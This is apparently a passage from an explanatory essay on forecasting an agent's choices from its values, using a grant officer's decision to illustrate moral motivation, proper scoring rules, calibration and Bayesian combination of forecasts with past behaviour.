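Behaviour can also change because the agent is getting better at pursuing the same values. A new grant officer may fund weak animal campaigns in her first year and none in her second because she has learned to recognise weak ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer what an agent wants while it is still learning. The researchers prove that some methods work under certain assumptions about how the agent learns, and that in other cases no guarantee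 is possible. For Mara, the predictor can ask whether she would make last year's grants again if she knew only what she knew then. If she would, she has probably kept her values and learned more about campaigns.

### Agents without values

Sometimes no part of the agent corresponds to the word "values". This is easiest to see in a group. Suppose three board members are choosing between the health programme, the campaign and a research fellowship, and rank them as follows.

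| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Health programme | Campaign | Fellowship |
| Member 2 | Campaign | Fellowship | Health programme |
| Member 3 | Fellowship | Health programme | Campaign |

A majority of the board prefers the health programme to the campaign, the campaign to the fellowship, and the fellowship to the health programme. No set of scores for the three options could match these preferences. If the board votes on two options at a time and eliminates the loser, the option left out of the first vote always wins. A predictor would therefore learn more from the order of the votes than from the foundation's stated values.

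A single person or AI system may be similar if its behaviour comes from many separate reactions that nothing coordinates. This shows when it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or when its choices depend on things like the order of the options. But the predictor should check that the situation is the same each time. As *Normative assumptions* notes, someone who prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch isn't inconsistent.

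A predictor can test whether values help by estimating them from half of the agent's choices and using them to predict the other half. If the estimated values do no better than always guessing the agent's most common choice, the predictor should stop using values and rely on the agent's past behaviour in similar situations. If they do better, they are useful even if nothing inside the agent corresponds to them.

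### Whether a moral judgement must motivate

So far we have assumed that if Mara sincerely thinks she ought to fund the campaign, she has at least some motivation to do it. Philosophers disagree about whether this has to be true. Bromwich (2013) defines motivational internalism as the claim that, necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something will be motivated to do it. Motivational externalists deny this. On their view, as Finlay (2012) explains in *Metaethics*, a moral judgement motivates only if the agent has some relevant desire. (This is separate from the dispute, described at the beginning, about whether moral doubts affect what an agent ought to do.)

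Externalists often appeal to the amoralist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes the amoralist as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgements but is completely indifferent to them. Bromwich notes that externalists use psychopaths and people with depression as everyday examples. An internalist can reply that the amoralist only uses moral words to report what other people consider wrong. This is plausible for some psychopaths, but less so for someone who, after caring about animals for years, becomes severely depressed and says she still ought to help them but can't make herself care.

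Weakness of will is a less convincing argument against internalism. If Mara thinks she ought to fund the campaign but backs out to avoid an argument, her judgement may still have motivated her, but not enough. Her case refutes only the stronger claim that people always do what they judge they ought to do. The depressed person is a harder case for internalists because she seems to have no motivation. Many internalists therefore claim only that a moral judgement motivates people insofar as they are rational.

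The philosopher Michael Smith defends a version of this weaker claim, and *Motivação moral* (2022), a survey article in Portuguese, examines his argument and reasons for externalism. Smith points out that when a good and strong-willed person changes her mind about what is right, her motivation reliably changes too. Internalists can explain this directly. Externalists seem to need to explain it by a general desire to do whatever is right, but Smith thinks a good person cares directly about other people's welfare, not about rightness as such. Yet that general desire seems natural in someone who is morally unsure. Mara doesn't know whether animals count morally, and a desire to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, would explain why she takes the question seriously.

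Brain research hasn't settled the crucial question of whether a moral belief can produce a desire or whether the desire must come before the belief. May (2012) argues in *Moral judgment and motivation* that the evidence he discusses shows at most that desires must precede normal action, which many opponents of externalism already accept.

The dispute has little effect on a forecast, because internalism doesn't specify how strong the motivation has to be. Suppose Mara's judgement moves her only a tenth as much as the earlier forecast assumed. The gap between the grants falls from 5 to 0.5, and the probability that she funds the campaign falls from 0.92 to 0.56. Internalism allows this and rules out only the case where the judgement has no effect and the probability is 0.50. It also may not apply to Mara, because it is about people who judge that they ought to do something, and she has only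 a 0.3 credence that animals count.

The two sides explain the same failure differently. Suppose one in ten officers who talk like Mara is indifferent to which grant is morally better. An internalist would say these officers don't sincerely hold the judgement, or aren't fully rational, while an externalist would say they lack the relevant desire. The forecast is 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.88 either way. But an internalist predictor would check whether Mara means what she says, and an externalist would also ask whether she cares about doing what's right. Asking whether she cares takes little effort, so it makes sense to do so whichever side is correct.

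### Why Mara chose the health programme

Suppose the predictor gives a 92% chance that Mara will fund the campaign, and she funds the health programme instead. This alone doesn't show that the forecast was mistaken, because it left an 8% chance that she wouldn't fund the campaign. How much the predictor should now doubt the forecast depends on how much they trusted it beforehand.

Say that the predictor gave a 90% chance that the model of Mara was right, and divided the other 10% equally among three ways it could be wrong. She might give the campaign only a 0.2 chance of working, follow her most credible view, or dislike the director by the equivalent of 8. These make the health programme 88%, 99% and 82% likely, or 90% on average. The chance that the model was wrong is now 0.1 × 0.90 ÷ (0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.076), or about 57%. (A predictor with these doubts should have forecast 0.84 in the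 first place.)

The predictor can separate all three explanations by asking Mara for the lowest chance of success at which she would have funded the campaign. If she averages over her moral views and has no other motive, her answer should be about one third, as before. The predictor should also find out what chance of success she gave the campaign at the time.

| Explanation | Lowest chance at which she would fund it | Chance she gave it on the day |
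|---|---|---|
| The model was right and she made a slip | One third | 0.5 |
| She had a different belief | One third | 0.2 |
| She follows her most credible view | None is high enough | 0.5 |
| She dislikes the director by 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Her notes from before the meeting are better evidence of what she believed than her memory is, because she may lower her estimate afterwards to justify the decision. The answer "None is high enough" shows that she isn't averaging with her stated numbers, but it doesn't show which rule she uses instead, because the voting rules and the highest median would give the same answer. She might also have become certain that animals don't count, so the predictor should ask for her credence again.

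An answer of 0.6 is ambiguous too, because Mara would also give it if she had no hidden motive but valued a success at about 56 instead of 100. To tell which is true, the predictor can ask her the same question about an identical campaign with a different director. If her answer falls to one third, her hidden motive concerned the original director. If it stays at 0.6, the predictor probably overestimated how much she values a success, or her motive has nothing to do with him. In that case, the predictor should next ask which grant she would recommend to another foundation.

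The diagnosis strongly affects the next forecast. Suppose the same director proposes another campaign, and Mara agrees that it has a 0.8 chance of working. At a precision of 0.5, the probability that she funds it is above 0.99 if the only difference last time was her belief, 0.95 if she dislikes the director, and below 0.01 if she follows her most credible view.

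## Scoring a forecast and combining it with the agent's record

Suppose two predictors forecast Mara's choice. The first thinks she is unsure whether animals count and averages over her moral views, and so gives the campaign a probability of 0.92. The second thinks she has made up her mind but doesn't know which way, and gives it 0.30. Once she has chosen, a scoring rule turns each forecast and the outcome into a penalty, so lower scores are better. (Some authors reverse the sign.)

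### Two scoring rules

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the agent takes the action and 0 if not. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the forecast probability of what happened.

| Forecast for the campaign | Brier, if she funds the campaign | Brier, if she funds the health programme | Logarithmic, if she funds the campaign | Logarithmic, if she funds the health programme |
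|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.006 | 0.846 | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |

Both rules are strictly proper, which means that a predictor can minimise the expected penalty only by reporting the probability they believe. For the Brier score, someone who believes q and reports p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

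The reported probability affects only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. A predictor who believes the probability is 0.92 therefore expects a penalty of 0.074 for reporting 0.92 and 0.080 for reporting 1.

Some natural alternatives lack this property. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the absolute difference between forecast and outcome as an example of an improper score. It rewards exaggeration: a predictor who believes 0.92 expects a penalty of 0.147 for reporting 0.92 but only 0.080 for reporting 1. Counting how often a forecast was on the right side of 0.5 neither rewards nor discourages exaggeration. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, this method gives the same score to any two forecasts on the same side of the threshold, such as 0.51 and 0.99.

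The two proper rules can disagree about which of two imperfect predictors is better. Suppose one grant officer in ten funds a certain kind of campaign. One predictor always says 0.001 and another always says 0.25. The first has the better average Brier score (0.100 against 0.113), but the second has the better average logarithmic score (0.40 against 0.69), because the logarithmic score heavily penalises giving a very low probability to something that then happens. More data won't remove such disagreements, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), so the choice of rule should depend on what the forecast is for. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests the logarithmic score where overconfidence could put lives at risk and the Brier score where it is less dangerous. If a charity will hire staff after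 being told that Mara's money is certain, the logarithmic score is the better choice.

### Why one outcome shows little

If Mara funds the health programme, the forecast of 0.92 gets a Brier penalty more than nine times that of the forecast of 0.30. That outcome is 8.75 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first (0.70 ÷ 0.08), so it is fair evidence for the second predictor's account of Mara over the first's. But it is poor evidence about how good either predictor is, since even a correct forecast of 0.92 misses 8% of the time.

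To judge a predictor, we need many forecasts. A predictor is calibrated if events it calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose the first predictor has said 0.92 on 25 occasions. If those forecasts were calibrated, there would be only about a 5% chance of five or more misses, so five misses would be evidence against calibration. Four or fewer wouldn't be very reassuring, because there would still be a 42% chance of so few if the predictions came true only 80% of the time.

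Calibration alone doesn't show that a predictor can tell agents apart. If grant officers fund campaigns in 20% of cases, a predictor who says 0.20 every time is calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.16, but can't tell one officer from another. Another predictor, who says 0.80 for a fifth of the officers and 0.05 for the rest, is also calibrated and has an average score of 0.07. The improvement of 0.09 equals the variance of the second predictor's forecasts. This is an instance of a general result described in *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009), that the expected value of any strictly proper score splits into parts, one of which measures calibration.

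### Mara's record as the benchmark

A predictor could ignore Mara's values and use only her past choices. Suppose she has chosen between a health project and an animal project at ten earlier meetings, and picked the animal project twice. From this record, the predictor would give the campaign a probability of 0.20. Working out her credences, her weighing rule and her precision takes much more effort, and is worth it only if the resulting forecasts score better than this simple frequency.

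The comparison should use the same later choices for both methods. Suppose she again funds two animal projects over the next ten meetings. Forecasting 0.20 each time, based on her record, gives an average Brier score of 0.16. The value-based forecasts were 0.6 for five of the projects and 0.1 for the other five, and their average score is 0.145. They were too high overall, since they implied 3.5 animal grants instead of 2, but they score better because both projects she funded were among the five given 0.6. If she had turned down just one of those two, the record-based forecast would have scored better, with 0.10 against 0.165.

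Mara's record already reflects habits, dislikes and office rules that she never mentions, but it doesn't account for anything new. If a convincing study raises her estimate of the campaign's chances from 0.5 to 0.8, a forecast based on her values rises, while the frequency is still 0.20. The frequency also stays the same if the foundation drops a rule that used to exclude most animal projects, or if she moves to a job where she chooses between grants of a kind she has never handled. Her values also help when the record is short, because two choices out of ten are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 6% to 51%.

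### Evidence on past behaviour and intentions

Psychologists have often tested whether past behaviour improves predictions based on people's stated intentions. *The reasoned action approach applied to health behavior* (Hagger, Polet and Lintunen, 2018) combined studies of behaviour such as exercise, diet and drug use. Intentions and related beliefs accounted for 24% of the variation in later behaviour, and adding past behaviour raised this to 34%. If half of people take an action, adding past behaviour would raise the forecast probability from about 0.71 to 0.77 for someone whose predicted behaviour is one standard deviation above average.

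Intentions still predicted behaviour once the model included past behaviour, but their standardised coefficient fell from 0.37 to 0.18. The coefficient for past behaviour was 0.41. These figures may overstate how well past behaviour predicts later behaviour, because most studies asked people to report both, usually in the same format.

*Effects of habit and intention on behavior* (Hagger, Hamilton and colleagues, 2023), a larger meta-analysis of 267 studies with 107,813 participants, supports the same conclusion. Intentions and measures of habit together accounted for 18% of the variation in behaviour, and adding past behaviour raised this to 24%.

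Asking about intentions is still worthwhile for a predictor who already has the agent's record, though the gain is modest. In *The contribution and interplay of implicit and explicit processes on physical activity*, past exercise alone accounted for 20.3% of the variation in later exercise, and adding intentions raised this to 25.9%.

The balance between the forecast and the agent's record may depend on the kind of action. In *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*, Ouellette and Wood (1998) distinguished actions people do daily or weekly in stable circumstances, such as wearing a seat belt, from those they do once or twice a year in changing circumstances, such as giving blood.

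| Kind of behaviour | Coefficient for past behaviour | Coefficient for intention |
|---|---|---|
| Daily or weekly, stable circumstances | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Once or twice a year, changing circumstances | 0.12 | 0.62 |

This reversal rests on only eight results for the first group and six for the second, and later work has only partly confirmed it. The 2023 meta-analysis found that habit mattered more for frequent behaviour in stable circumstances, but it did not find that intentions mattered less. In 2018, Hagger and colleagues found no significant difference between frequent and infrequent behaviours, and the differences they did see were in the opposite direction. It is reasonable to trust Mara's record more for grants she renews every month than for a kind she considers once a year, but there is no good basis for a precise adjustment.

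### Combining the two

A predictor doesn't have to choose between Mara's values and her record. "Her record governs what she does" can be one more hypothesis in a mixture forecast. Suppose the predictor gives a weight of 0.4 to the hypothesis that she maximises expected choice-worthiness, 0.3 to the hypothesis that she follows her most credible view, and 0.3 to her record. Before rounding, the 0.92 is 0.924, so the forecast for the campaign is

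0.4 × 0.924 + 0.3 × 0.007 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.43

Mara then funds the health programme. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability its hypothesis gave to this outcome, then divides by the total so the new weights add up to 1.

| Hypothesis | Old weight | Probability of the health programme | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She maximises expected choice-worthiness | 0.4 | 0.076 | 0.030 | 0.053 |
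| She follows her most credible view | 0.3 | 0.993 | 0.298 | 0.524 |
| Her record governs | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.240 | 0.422 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.568 | 1 |

For the next choice of the same kind, the forecast is

0.053 × 0.924 + 0.524 × 0.007 + 0.422 × 0.20 = 0.14

(Her record is now two out of eleven, which would lower this to 0.13.) If she had funded the campaign instead, the weight on the first hypothesis would have risen to 0.86 and the next forecast to 0.82.

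One choice moves the forecast this far only because the first hypothesis gave such an extreme probability. The evidence on people's stated values supports a lower precision, perhaps 0.14. At that precision, the campaign has a probability of 0.67 if the agent averages and 0.20 if it follows the most credible view. The combined forecast would start at 0.39 and fall only to 0.30. A predictor who overstates how reliably people act on their values will therefore revise the forecast too much when someone doesn't.

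Seeing her fund more health projects would do little to separate the two remaining hypotheses, because each health project she funds multiplies the odds in favour of the most credible view by only 1.24. A single campaign grant would multiply the odds in favour of her record by almost 30.

Bayes' rule can only move weight between the hypotheses on the list. If Mara turned the campaign down because of its director, a reason not on the list, the weight goes to whichever listed hypothesis makes the most similar predictions, so the predictor still has to look for the cause of the miss. But if a listed hypothesis predicts well, the combined forecasts score only a little worse than it does. If that hypothesis has a starting weight of 0.3, the combined forecasts give the whole sequence of her choices at least 0.3 times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Their total logarithmic score is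 therefore at most ln(1 ÷ 0.3), or about 1.2, worse than the hypothesis's, however many choices she makes.

### Which past choices to count

The 0.20 rate depends on which past choices the predictor treats as comparable. Mara may have picked the animal project over a health project in 2 of 10 choices, but in 1 of the 2 choices where she thought the animal project had an even chance of working. Using 0.50 instead of 0.20 would raise the combined forecast from 0.43 to 0.52.

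A narrow class is more relevant but contains fewer choices. One compromise is to count the rate in the wider class as extra observations in the narrow one. If the wider rate of 0.20 counts as ten observations, and the narrow class has one positive case in two choices, the estimate for the narrow class is (1 + 10 × 0.20) ÷ (2 + 10) = 0.25. Ten is a judgement call, and the number should be smaller if Mara treats strong and weak projects very differently.

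Ouellette and Wood offer a useful test of similarity. They count circumstances as stable if the features that support the behaviour stay the same, even if superficial details change. For Mara, a different month or a new letterhead wouldn't matter, but a different chair or a form that no longer shows last year's grants might.

The predictor must also check that the weights fit the record. If the ten earlier choices had been just like this one, an officer who averaged with a precision of 0.5 would have had less than a one in ten million chance of picking the animal project only twice. A weight of 0.4 on that hypothesis would then be far too high. The weight makes sense only if most of the earlier animal projects were weak enough for an averaging officer to turn them down too. But that would make them less comparable to the campaign, so the predictor should rely less on the 0.20 from the record.

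### Changing the weights afterwards

If the predictor chooses the weights after Mara acts, a good score is no evidence that the predictor understands her. The three hypotheses give probabilities from 0.007 to 0.924, and the predictor could choose weights to get any forecast in between. For example, after Mara funds the health programme, the predictor may feel that the most credible view obviously deserved a weight of 0.8. With 0.1 for each of the others, the forecast would have been 0.12, which would have lowered the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.01.

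Bayes' rule also changes the weights after the outcome, but it fixes the size of the change in advance. The new weights apply only to the next forecast, so the score for the original forecast of 0.43 stays the same.

The same problem can arise over many choices. In the example of ten later meetings, lowering the five forecasts of 0.6 to 0.4 would have improved the average score from 0.145 to 0.125. Fitting a model by minimising its average score is legitimate, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that maximum likelihood does this with the logarithmic score. But the predictor can't use the same ten choices to show that the adjusted model works, and needs to test it on choices that played no part in the adjustment. The predictor also needs to choose the comparison class before seeing the outcome, because afterwards it can usually find one that fits.

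### Judging someone else's forecast

These questions catch most of the problems.

- Does the forecast name a definite action and a date, and did the predictor write it down before the outcome?
- How often has the agent taken this action before, in how many choices, and who decided which choices were comparable?
- On choices the predictor hadn't already used, did their forecasts get a better average Brier or logarithmic score than that frequency?
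- When the predictor says 80%, does it happen about 80% of the time, and over how many forecasts?
- Does the forecast use the agent's own values and beliefs, or the predictor's?
- If the predictor considered several accounts of the agent, did they average the resulting probabilities, or average the accounts into an agent who fits none of them?
- How far does the forecast move if the least certain number changes by a plausible amount?
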